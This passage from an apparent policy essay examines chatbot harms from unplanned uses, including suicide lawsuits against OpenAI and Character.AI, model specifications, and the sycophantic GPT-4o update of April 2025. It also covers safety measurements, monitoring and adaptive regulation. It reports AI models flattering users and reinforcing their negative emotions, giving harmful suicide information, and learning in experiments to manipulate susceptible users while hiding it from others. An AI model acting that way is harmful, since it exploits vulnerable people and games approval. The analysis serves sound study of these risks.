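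Adam Raine died in April 2025, aged 16, and his family sued OpenAI that August. Fortune (2025) reported that he first asked ChatGPT for help with homework and preparing for his driving test, and later told it about his mental health struggles. The family alleges that ChatGPT gave him harmful information about suicide and often failed to direct him to help, and that OpenAI's own systems had flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm content. If that number is right, the company had detected signs of risk but lacked a procedure that would have made someone act on them.

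Character.AI sold role-play with invented characters, so most of Garcia's complaint was about the product's intended use. Adam Raine started by using a chatbot for schoolwork and gradually came to confide in it, as the office worker had started with email. The Raine case is therefore the better test of how the law treats unplanned uses of a general-purpose product.

Complaints also leave things out. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the family suing it quoted selected parts of the chats without the necessary context. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only some of them sealed. Even full transcripts, which would settle what ChatGPT wrote, would not show what would have happened without it.

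### Which uses a maker has to expect

In its November 2025 court response to the Raine family, OpenAI attributed Adam Raine's death in part to "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations*. PC Gamer reported that OpenAI relied partly on its terms of use, which forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, and argued that Raine had suicidal thoughts before he ever used it. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming the boy for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

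OpenAI's list combines different kinds of use. A use is unauthorised if the maker forbids it and unintended if the maker never planned it, but a maker may still be able to foresee either kind. US product liability law varies from state to state, but it generally holds makers responsible for dangers in the uses they could reasonably expect, including some careless or forbidden ones. A chair maker, for example, should expect people to stand on a chair to change a light bulb. A court therefore can't decide liability from the terms of use alone, although it may consider them when it divides the blame.

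A company's own predictions about its product can become evidence of the harms it could foresee. Garcia alleged that in 2021 Google had refused to release an earlier chatbot by Character.AI's founders, citing its safety policies, and that Google employees had worried that users would read too much meaning into the chatbot's replies. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway ruled that Garcia could pursue most of her claims. On the facts alleged, the judge found, the companies had "created a foreseeable risk of harm" by releasing Character.AI and owed its users a duty of care, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

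By the same reasoning, OpenAI's 2024 warning about emotional reliance and its later estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning could help people who sue over such uses. After publishing that estimate, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that it didn't expect such conversations. This legal risk might discourage companies from studying how people use their products, or at least from publishing the results. A court can reduce that disincentive by also asking what a careful company would have discovered, so that a developer gains nothing by choosing not to look.

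Foreseeability is only part of a claim. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) explains that product liability covers manufacturing mistakes, unsafe designs and missing or ineffective warnings. In a design claim, plaintiffs often have to show that the maker could have chosen a safer design. The Raine family argues that OpenAI could have cut off conversations about self-harm, since it already blocks requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The comparison shows that blocking is technically possible, but not that ending a conversation is the safest response to someone in a crisis, who might have nobody else to talk to.

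These rules apply to products, and the defendants in the Garcia case argued that Character.AI was not a product and that the First Amendment protected its output. Conway treated the app as a product for claims that arose from its design, but not for those that arose from the ideas or expressions in it. Chambers and Partners' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) interprets this as extending to chatbots an approach that courts had developed for social media. An article on Mondaq describes the question as still open, which is fair, since one trial judge's pretrial ruling doesn't bind other courts.

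The line between design and expression will be hard to apply to the office worker, because he knows the company's design choices only through the sentences the model writes. The sympathetic sentence he reads at midnight is expression, but the company's decision to train the model to be sympathetic, or to have it remember last night's conversation, is design.

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law from 1998, would require a seller to warn customers about a danger discovered after the sale if a reasonable seller would do so. This duty applies if the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk, it can identify the people who are unaware of the risk, a warning can reach them and be useful, and the risk is serious enough to justify the effort. Not every state accepts such a duty. A chatbot company can show every user a warning the same afternoon, while a carmaker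 may struggle to find the third owner of an old car. For appropriated uses, knowledge of the risk is the hard condition to meet, because the company first has to find out what people are doing with the product. The company also keeps running and changing the product, so a court might well ask why it didn't fix the danger instead of warning about it.

OpenAI has made a related argument in a case about misuse. It told a federal court in Florida that it could not have known what the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University was planning, and that it had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the attack (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* summarises the filing). One man's crime is much harder to foresee than the likelihood that some of several hundred million users will be in despair.

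### Where the cases stand

Garcia's case ended without a trial. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reported in January that the companies had agreed in principle to settle it and several others. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). ABC17 News reported that the defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available. The families may have received compensation, but the public still has only untested allegations about what happened.

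The Raine case is still in its preliminary stages. At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge combined it with 12 other cases against OpenAI so they could share evidence and legal rulings, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). In August, another judge approved the lawyers who will lead for the plaintiffs (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Four more people's cases, filed on October 14, are likely to join the group.

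Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same day, and Florida had done so in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse the company of claiming its products were safe when they were not. The states' examples include encouraging delusions and giving bad medical and tax advice. The states also describe ChatGPT's flattery and imitation of human emotion as attempts to make users dependent. A state may be able to win a claim about misleading statements without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death or that OpenAI intended any particular use.

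Like other reports, the thirteen lawsuits can't show how often chatbots do harm. Families are more likely to sue over a death than over a year of worsening loneliness, and lawyers choose cases they think they can win. The lawsuits are most useful as signals of possible harm and as a way to obtain records that the companies would not otherwise release.

### Character.AI's restrictions and bankruptcy

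Character.AI was rated for ages 12 and over until August 2024. In October 2025, a year after Garcia sued, the company announced it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters. The lawsuits probably contributed to that decision, though the timing alone can't prove it. Rowe and colleagues found a small burst of grief posts around the same time.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company owed more than $50 million and blamed high development costs. The company's explanation doesn't mention the lawsuits against it, and the terms of its settlements are not public, so it is unclear whether the lawsuits contributed to the bankruptcy.

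At an auction in December, a company called Smirks and Pangs won the Character.ai platform, including the app, brand and AI models, with a bid of more than $32 million, and Disney won a licence to some of the technology and certain legal claims with a bid of $20 million. According to Garcia, Google had agreed in August 2024 to a $2.7 billion deal for a licence to Character.ai's language model. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company promises that adult users will keep their characters and chat histories under the new owner, but says it will not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18.

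Neither sale is final. The bankruptcy court has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8, and the company expects to complete the sales around the end of the month. It has asked the court to let it sell its assets free of existing claims, as far as the law allows. If the court agrees, the app will continue under its new owner, but anyone the platform harmed before the sale will generally have to seek compensation from the old company's remaining money, alongside its other creditors.

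## How developers handle uses they did not design

Character.AI could bar users under 18 from open-ended chats, but the maker of a general-purpose assistant can't bar such chats in response to every risky use, because they are most of what it sells. The company can forbid particular uses, but it also has to prepare its model for uses that nobody there has thought of.

### Forbidden uses and general principles

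A list of forbidden uses is easy to explain and fairly easy to check. A tester can ask a model for bomb-making instructions a thousand times and count the refusals. But a use can't go on the list until someone thinks of it, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that most organisations don't systematically list even the ways people might misuse their systems. Lists also work badly for uses that are mostly harmless. A company that forbade its assistant to discuss divorce would keep an office worker from confiding in it about a divorce, but would also turn away parents who wanted to know how to tell their children.

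Developers can instead train a model on general principles and rely on it to apply them to new cases. A model trained to support people's friendships has some guidance when a user mentions that he no longer returns his sister's calls, even if nobody at the company pictured that conversation. But testers can't check a principle by counting refusals, and reasonable people will disagree about whether a reply followed it.

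OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the document combines a fairly small set of hard rules, which users can't override, with a larger set of defaults, which they can. OpenAI argues that even a highly capable model needs more than an instruction to be helpful and safe, because people disagree about what that means and greater intelligence doesn't settle which trade-offs to make. A written rule also gives outsiders something specific to dispute.

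Forethought's *What should go in a model spec?* adds that a good specification helps people predict how a model will behave and judge whether it suits their purpose before they use it. This helps a business choosing a model more than it helps the office worker, who never chose the model as a confidant.

In one example from the October 2025 edition of the Spec, a company has told the model to tutor a pupil in algebra by giving hints and never the full solution (OpenAI, 2025). If the pupil tells the model to ignore those instructions and solve the problem, the model should keep giving hints, because the company's instructions outrank the pupil's. This protects the pupil only because the company expected him to look for a shortcut. If he pastes the same problem into an ordinary assistant, no such instruction applies.

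Developers can also test for unplanned uses already seen elsewhere. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by people at Google, proposes writing out a "critical user journey" that describes who the user is, what they want and the steps they take. It also proposes testing the model on common unintended uses, including "off-label reliance", a term borrowed from medicine. The office worker's journey would run from his first email to the evening he decides not to call the doctor.

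### What OpenAI and Anthropic write about reliance

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The new edition is organised around five values, two of which bear directly on reliance. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected.

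*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a warning against two opposite errors. A model can fail people in cases they did not fully anticipate if it "optimizes for immediate approval", or it can take the choice away from them by privately deciding what they really want. OpenAI wants the model to mention what a user might later regret, such as sending an angry email, and then leave the decision to the user.

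The 2025 edition was more specific about companionship. OpenAI forbade the model to take part in any relationship that undermines a user's capacity or desire for human relationships, and neither users nor business customers could override this rule. In one example, a user is thinking of giving up on all his friends. The model may suggest that he tell them how he feels or talk to someone else he trusts, but it may not encourage him to rely on the assistant instead. The same edition barred the model from pursuing revenue for OpenAI. The company has since described this as part of a commitment not to optimise for "non-beneficial time-on-site", a standard that lets OpenAI decide what time is beneficial.

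Anthropic gives similar guidance in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour it intends for its models. The January 2026 version asks Claude not to flatter people or try to increase their engagement or reliance. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, so Claude can write code for someone who just wants the code, but should take more care with someone who has said they want to learn. It may give emotional support while showing that it cares whether the person has other support.

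Both companies therefore appeal to what users would think on reflection, but they rely on different means. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's as an account of character and virtue. He thinks the 2026 revision widened the difference. He also complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The office worker is a difficult case because he stops mentioning his friends without ever saying that he is giving up on them.

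Neither document is evidence of how the models behave. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may fall short of the constitution. OpenAI explains that training can't cover every rare situation among so many users, and that a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

### Training on approval

One reason for such failures is that developers often train assistants on people's immediate preferences. A person sees two replies to the same message and picks one. From many such choices the developer builds a reward model, a program that gives every reply a score, r. A common version assumes that the chance of someone preferring reply A to reply B is

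1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose people prefer a flattering reply to a candid one in 60% of comparisons. The formula then scores the flattering reply higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. Further training makes the assistant more likely to produce whatever scores higher, so a modest majority preference for flattery can lead it to flatter nearly everyone, including the people who preferred candour.

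People also rate a reply before they know how it will affect them. The office worker may approve of a sympathetic answer and wish three months later that it had advised him to see a doctor, but nothing connects his regret to that answer. In the trial of warm and cold chatbots, most of the warm models' advantage in ratings had disappeared within a month.

Training a model on user approval can also harm a few users while pleasing the rest. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving normally with the others. Real users may respond differently, but the experiment shows how a good average rating can hide harm to the most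 vulnerable.

A developer could ask people for a second rating weeks later. That would help reveal advice that turned out badly, but it would be less likely to reveal attachment, because someone who has come to depend on a chatbot may sincerely approve of it. Hannah Rose Kirk, who led the trial of warm and cold chatbots, and four colleagues address this problem in *Why human–AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025). Alignment usually means making an AI system act on people's goals and values, but they point out that these can change during a long relationship with the system, partly because of how it behaves. They warn of what they call social reward hacking, in which an AI system uses social cues to win higher ratings or longer conversations at the expense of the user's long-term well-being.

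One proposal is to judge a person's relationship with an AI by whether it supports competence, autonomy and connection with others, three needs that psychologists consider basic. This gives developers something to assess besides user satisfaction. For example, an AI tutor that writes out the answers may satisfy pupils without making them more competent.

Socioaffective alignment is a research programme rather than a training method, and it leaves open which view a developer should follow when a user changes his mind about depending on an assistant. Suppose the office worker says after a month that he doesn't want to depend on one, and after a year that he is happy to. If the developer accepts his later view, it could be rewarding the influence it was worried about, but if it insists on his earlier view, it is overruling an adult about his own life.

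### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI updated GPT-4o using a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people gave in ChatGPT. The update also included other changes, such as better use of memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial. OpenAI described the results in public accounts on April 29 and May 2, 2025. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

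The following invented numbers show how that can happen. The main signal scores a candid reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users' ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.8. If the ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the flattering reply wins when

0.6(1 − w) + 0.8w > 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w

which is true when w exceeds 0.4. Nobody has to decide to reward flattery. It's enough to give slightly too much weight to a signal that is usually useful.

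The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests before release, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. No test measured flattery. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, though they were mostly concerned about tone and style. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

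The user trial was especially unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured approval, which is much the same thing the new reward had increased. A model that training has made better at winning approval will do well on such a test whether or not it has improved in any other way.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. The company said the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday it had recognised a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day. It then promised to test for flattery, give more weight to testers' impressions, and treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release even when the metrics looked good.

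This correction was much faster than those for diet pills or leaded petrol, but a model that was only slightly too agreeable would have passed the same tests and might have stayed in use for months.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and, without warning, removed GPT-4o, a model many people were fond of, from ChatGPT. Users protested, some because the removal had disrupted their work and others because they felt they had lost a friend. Within about a day, chief executive Sam Altman promised to restore access for paying subscribers, and he later conceded that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on had been a mistake.

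OpenAI announced at the end of January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, and that it had responded to people who missed the model's warmth by letting users adjust the tone of newer ones. The 0.1% figure is a misleading measure of attachment because free users could no longer choose GPT-4o, so the share among people who had the option must have been higher. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users can be several hundred thousand people.

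The largest bursts of grief in the Reddit posts that Rowe and colleagues studied coincided with these two withdrawals. Two weeks' notice evidently did not prevent the second burst, though the people still using GPT-4o by then were probably the most attached to it. A developer that finds its product is fostering dependence therefore can't simply remove the cause. Doctors reduce the dose of some drugs gradually because stopping suddenly is dangerous, and a developer could try something similar, such as letting users move to a less effusive model over several months. It would have to test whether this helps, because a slow withdrawal also prolongs any harm the model is doing. Posts written in the first week can't show whether the people grieving were better or worse off by the summer.

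### Safeguards and who measured them

OpenAI changed how ChatGPT responds to people in distress on October 3, 2025. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental-health experts and achieved a 65 to 80% reduction in responses that fell short of its standards.

| Type of conversation | Estimated fall in poor responses in real use | Fall in poor responses compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | Acceptable responses in a difficult automated test, before and after |
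| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

The improvement is probably real, because all three measures show one, but its size is much less certain. On emotional reliance, the automated test implies that poor responses fell from 50% to 3%, a reduction of 94%, while the clinicians found a reduction of 42%. Part of the gap arises because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o instead of the previous GPT-5. These replies are also difficult to judge, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time.

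OpenAI wrote the standards, chose the conversations and published the results. The figures all measure the model's replies, not whether anyone became less dependent or got help sooner.

Other changes affect the product rather than the model's replies. In December 2025, OpenAI described reminders to take a break during long sessions, guidance on notifying parents, and a council of experts on well-being. To learn whether the reminders shorten sessions or benefit users, OpenAI could withhold them from a random group.

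In March 2026 OpenAI also published a set of test scenarios covering as much of the Model Spec as possible. It reported that newer models complied more often, but that a small part of the improvement came from judging older models by newer rules.

In October 2026, the child-safety group Common Sense Media judged ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding that it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). This doesn't contradict OpenAI's figures, because a model can fail much less often than it used to and still fail in ways that a parent would not accept.

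### Long conversations

A test of one reply can't show how a model behaves after hours of conversation. OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could weaken in long ones. ChatGPT might refer someone to a suicide hotline at first, then many messages later give an answer that breaks its rules.

Anthropic measured a similar gap in *Protecting the well-being of our users* (December 2025). Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in 86% of test conversations of several turns. It responded appropriately in 70% of real conversations that it took over from older versions of Claude, which had handled some of them badly. An earlier model, Opus 4.1, scored almost as high on the single messages (97.2%), but only 56% in the longer test conversations and 36% in the real ones.

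Even these tests cover only one conversation, but the office worker's habit took months to form, so every reply he received might pass. A tester would have to notice that he had discussed the same marriage on sixty evenings and that nobody had asked since spring whether he had seen a doctor. A model with access to earlier conversations might detect this pattern, and Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's current Spec includes guidance on using memories to understand what people intend. But memory could also make the assistant a better confidant, and therefore more tempting to return to.

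### Monitoring and privacy

A developer has to examine how people use a model after release to find harmful patterns that tests miss. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues argue that complaints alone are unlikely to be enough, partly because people change what they ask as they gain experience with a model. They would like monitoring to eventually cover users' health, but acknowledge that privacy and the separation of data between organisations make this difficult. If a developer linked the office worker's chats to his medical records, it could discover that he is avoiding his doctor, but many people would consider linking them worse than the problem it solved.

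Monitoring can also drive away the people it is supposed to protect. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI disclosed that it scans conversations automatically and, after human review, may refer imminent threats of serious physical harm to the police. This may save lives, but someone who fears that a frank remark about suicide will get a stranger involved may say less or move to a product with no monitoring.

Anthropic's Clio avoids some of this conflict because it reports only on groups of conversations. It can show a developer that many users are putting off medical care, and the developer can then change the model for everyone. However, it can't help an individual user who needs immediate help.

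Many products also reach people through businesses that build on someone else's model, and these businesses may not monitor the products at all. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites a survey in which fewer than half of organisations, and 9% of small firms, monitored the AI systems they used.

### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model can't see the conversations people have with their own copies, and anyone can retrain a copy to remove its safeguards. The developer can release a better version, but nobody has to install it. If GPT-4o had been open-weight, OpenAI could not have undone the April update for everyone who had downloaded it.

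Adopted models can be hard to remove even for companies that want to, because they have to rebuild and retest the systems they adapted to the model. In a November 2026 report, the Republican chairs of two US House committees warned that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were coming to rely on Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap and easy to customise, and that removing them later would take years, according to *The Record*. The chairs are concerned about national security rather than lonely users, and they have a political interest in promoting American models. Still, they describe the same kind of entrenchment Collingridge did, in software that is only a few years old.

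Open weights also have advantages for uses that developers did not design. Users who depend on a model can keep it, so a company cannot take it away and cause the kind of grief that followed GPT-4o's withdrawal. People can run a model on their own computers and confide in it without anyone else storing the conversation. Independent researchers can alter the model without asking a company for permission, as researchers did with Llama for the trial of warm and cold chatbots.

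### A proposal for long-term evaluation

Williams and Scurrell propose that independent evaluators organise their tests around stages of life. They argue that developers mostly test for a typical healthy adult, and that some harms accumulate over months and so escape any fixed test before release. They identify five characteristics that affect how easily AI harms someone:

- how well the person understands what the system is
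- how easily they can stop using it
- whether they are still learning a skill that they hand over to it
- how much is at stake in the decisions they make with it
- how likely it is to replace their human relationships

Evaluators would assess these risks at six stages, from early childhood to old age, using automated simulations, expert testers and monitoring after release.

The proposal's main strength is that it specifies what to measure over time. Evaluators would track how long people take to stop a session, how often they return, how well they perform without the AI, and how their time with it compares with their time with other people. These measures apply to any use, planned or not. They would also draw attention to older adults, for whom Williams and Scurrell consider four of the five characteristics elevated, a higher count than at any other stage of life.

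Age is a crude guide to vulnerability, however. For adults aged 26 to 64, the framework emphasises only the stakes of their decisions, and focuses mainly on people who trust a wrong answer at work. If the office worker is 45, the framework would give little weight to the risk that an assistant will replace his friends. He is vulnerable because his marriage has just ended, which can happen at any age. Evaluators could fix this by adding life events such as bereavement, divorce and illness, but they would have to ask people about these events.

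The measures also need a comparison group. If the office worker spends an hour a day with the assistant, and his time with other people falls from four hours a day to two after his divorce, the ratio of AI time to human time doubles even though his use of the assistant hasn't changed. Simulated users can show whether a model grows more intimate over a hundred conversations, but they can't show whether using it affects a person's other relationships.

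A developer could provide the comparison by recruiting volunteers when they sign up and randomly assigning half of them to a version that more actively encourages outside help and friendships. It would then ask both groups about their lives after one, six and twelve months. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, it would need about 6,400 people in each group at the end, or 12,800 in each group at the start if half drop out. That is a tiny share of ChatGPT's users. Although models change quickly, some are available long enough for such a study. GPT-4o was available for most of the 21 months between its release and retirement.

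Williams and Scurrell want outside evaluators to do this work because developers have a commercial interest in releasing their products. But when a model runs on a developer's servers, evaluators can't see how often people return, or assign people to different versions of the model, unless the developer cooperates or is legally required to.

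## Rules built to be revised

A legislature could require developers to cooperate with outside evaluators, but it would have to write that law, and any limits on the products, before the evaluators had results. Under adaptive governance, lawmakers in that position set out in advance how and when a rule will be revised as evidence arrives, which brings the rule closer to what Collingridge called a corrigible decision.

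A rule built to be revised is provisional, someone has the money and the duty to collect evidence about it, a date or an event triggers a review, and someone has the legal power to change the rule afterwards. Suppose a city lowers the speed limit near its schools for three years. It pays researchers to count injuries on those streets and on similar streets with the old limit, and it sets a date for the council to vote again. If the city had instead changed the limit only after a car killed a child, it would know about one death but very little about whether the old limit had been working.

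### Five programmes out of 32

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for such rules in the US government, mainly in health, safety and environmental regulation. They counted a programme as planned adaptation if officials had committed in advance to reconsider a policy from scratch and were systematically gathering new facts to do so. The researchers collected 32 reported initiatives for reviewing old rules, and five qualified.

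The researchers excluded more than half of the 32 cases because they could not confirm that these had happened or had affected anything substantial. Six were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. In some of the others, officials changed or scrapped rules without new information about their effects. In others, officials gathered such information but did not change the rules. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, for example, published studies on how well its past safety rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case in which anyone had used one to adjust a rule.

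The five were air quality standards, aviation safety, drug safety (in what McCray and colleagues call a weak form), and nutrition standards for people and for animals. In aviation, accidents rather than set dates trigger a review. The National Transportation Safety Board keeps teams ready to investigate every civil aviation accident, and since 1975 it has been independent of the regulator that certifies aircraft. It has made more than 10,000 recommendations on all kinds of transport, and the responsible authorities have carried out over 80% of them.

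The share of all rules that work this way is probably much lower than five in 32, because the list was informal and included only initiatives that somebody had described as a review.

### Fifty years of the soot standard

The National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS) programme, in which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits six common pollutants, is the most developed of the five. In 1977 Congress required the EPA to review each standard every five years, starting in 1980. EPA scientists summarise the research, and a committee of outside experts checks the summary and recommends changes. The head of the agency then decides, and must explain any important departure from the committee's advice. Congress also funded a ten-year research programme on soot and other fine particles, aimed at the questions the EPA would have to answer in its next reviews.

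The table follows the annual limit for particles, using EPA's *Timeline of Particulate Matter (PM) National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS)*.

| Year of decision | Particles covered | Annual limit, in micrograms per cubic metre |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1971 | All suspended particles | 75 |
| 1987 | Up to 10 micrometres across | 50 |
| 1997 | Up to 2.5 micrometres across | 15 |
| 2006 | Up to 2.5 micrometres across | 15 (but the daily limit fell from 65 to 35) |
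| 2013 | Up to 2.5 micrometres across | 12 |
| 2020 | Up to 2.5 micrometres across | 12 |
| 2024 | Up to 2.5 micrometres across | 9 |

The change in the middle column matters at least as much as the falling numbers. Early policy targeted visible black smoke. Studies then linked illness most strongly to smaller particles, and EPA changed what it measured. McCray and colleagues ask whether this would have happened as readily without compulsory reviews. No one can know, but the question matters because, by estimates they quote, controlling particles accounted for about two thirds of the benefits of all US regulation.

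The timetable has worked less well. EPA first revised the particle standard seven years after the first deadline, and it began several reviews only because someone had sued.

The latest revisions also show how hard it is to separate learning from politics. In 2020 the expert committee was divided, and EPA kept the limit at 12. By 2024 there were new studies and a new president, the committee agreed unanimously that 12 was too high, and EPA chose 9. No one can tell from the record how much of the change was due to the studies. In November 2025, under another administration, EPA asked the D.C. Circuit to strike down the agency's own rule, and the court refused in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). The judges called the five-year review duty an "action-forcing device", and held that EPA may also revise a standard between scheduled reviews without re-examining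 all the science. Business groups and 25 states asked the Supreme Court in August to review that decision, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026).

A revised limit still has to be implemented. EPA did not identify the areas that violate the 2024 standard within the two years it was given, and a federal court in California ordered it to do so by February 6, 2027 (Center for Biological Diversity, *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard*, 2026). The reviews of the other five pollutants were all overdue in April 2026, and the carbon monoxide review was last completed in 2011. Environmental groups used to sue over overdue reviews. Jenner & Block's *NAAQS* (2026), a law firm's survey of the litigation, finds that they have stopped because they expect to dislike the present EPA's decisions.

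### Late reviews, sunset clauses and sandboxes

Britain has tried the same idea across government. Departments generally have to review significant regulations within five years, but the Regulatory Policy Committee, an official watchdog, reported in *Defra improves performance on post-implementation reviews but other departments lag behind* (2025) that less than 40% were reviewed by the deadline. Of the reviews the committee scrutinised in the 2015–17 parliament, 19% recommended improvements to the policy. But the committee complained in *From review to reform* (2026) that reviews too often find a rule working less well than it should "and yet nothing changes".

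British departments face no penalty for skipping a review. In Australia, where the government names departments that are late, nearly all reviews are completed on time, according to the Social Market Foundation, a think tank. Reviews completed on time may still be poor, but they at least give departments a chance to change the rules.

A sunset clause is a harsher trigger, because the law expires on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. *An Experimental Test of Sunset Clauses* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) cites earlier research suggesting that bills with sunset clauses are more likely to pass, so legislators may add one simply to win a few votes rather than to learn how the law works. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy (2022) found that such clauses often fail to end emergency laws, and it considers the quality of the review before renewal central.

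Evidence on how sunset clauses work in practice was scarce when Bar‐Siman‐Tov (2018) surveyed it. A newer study compares US states from 1963 to 2022. Quandt, one of its authors, works for an institute that campaigns on regulation and summarises the results in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*. The gains were most consistent where the clause applied to a whole agency. Clauses on individual rules helped only if legislators really scrutinised the rule and it lapsed unless they acted. Otherwise the dates became "symbolic deadlines". The Cicero Institute's *New Research* presents the question as whether sunsets make government leaner and more efficient, but a leaner government does not necessarily have rules that fit the evidence better.

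A regulatory sandbox provisionally permits a product, usually for few customers and a limited time. Britain's financial regulator opened the best-known sandbox in 2016, and economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that firms it admitted went on to raise about 15% more capital. That finding doesn't show that the regulator changed any rule because of what it saw. A sandbox is also a weak test for uses nobody designed. If 300 customers try an assistant without serious harm, the risk per customer could still be as high as 1 in 100 (the 95% upper bound under the rule of three). A trial organised around the product's declared purpose may also end before anyone finds another use for it.

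### Objections from firms, campaigners and users

McCray and colleagues suspect that many companies would rather have a badly conceived rule than one that keeps upsetting their plans. They also take seriously the question of whether it is fair to enforce a rule that may soon disappear. Publishing the review date and the measure helps a firm see that a change is coming, but not what the change will be. Chatbot developers would still face uncertainty without scheduled reviews, because a death can lead to lawsuits and sudden laws.

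Regulated firms may also capture the review, because they can afford to argue the same case every five years and public-interest groups may not. Governments can also bias the evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *Ozone and Particulate Matter Air Standards* (2020) recounts that in 2018 EPA announced a faster timetable while disbanding a panel of specialists that had advised its staff. In all five programmes that McCray and colleagues found, the people who assess the evidence are separate from those who decide on the rule. This separation didn't stop EPA from changing its position with each administration, but it gave the judges in 2026 a scientific record to check the agency's reasons against.

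EPA's air standards show that reviews can tighten rules, although some critics expect reviews only to loosen them. EPA relaxed its ozone limit in 1979 (though it also changed what it measured) and then tightened it in 1997, 2008 and 2015, according to Legal Planet's *Evolving Air Quality Standards* (2023). Tightening is easier because courts have held that EPA may not consider cost when it sets or revises these limits, as Vargas (2026) explains in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*. A chatbot law would probably let the regulator consider cost, as well as the distress of users who lose a companion, which would make tightening harder than it has been for soot.

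The most serious objection to revisable rules is that some people are exposed to harm while everyone else learns from it. Researchers established the danger of fine particles largely by studying people who were breathing them, and the limit took 27 years to fall from 15 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. *Lessons of the Past* (Oye, 2016) describes a partial answer from medicine called adaptive licensing. A regulator approves a drug earlier, but only for patients whose likely benefit justifies the risk, and follows them closely through registries and health records before widening or narrowing the licence. For an AI assistant, that might mean releasing a new memory feature to adults first. This approach does not resolve the objection when the harm is irreversible and the people exposed gain little.

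### Changing what surrounds the product

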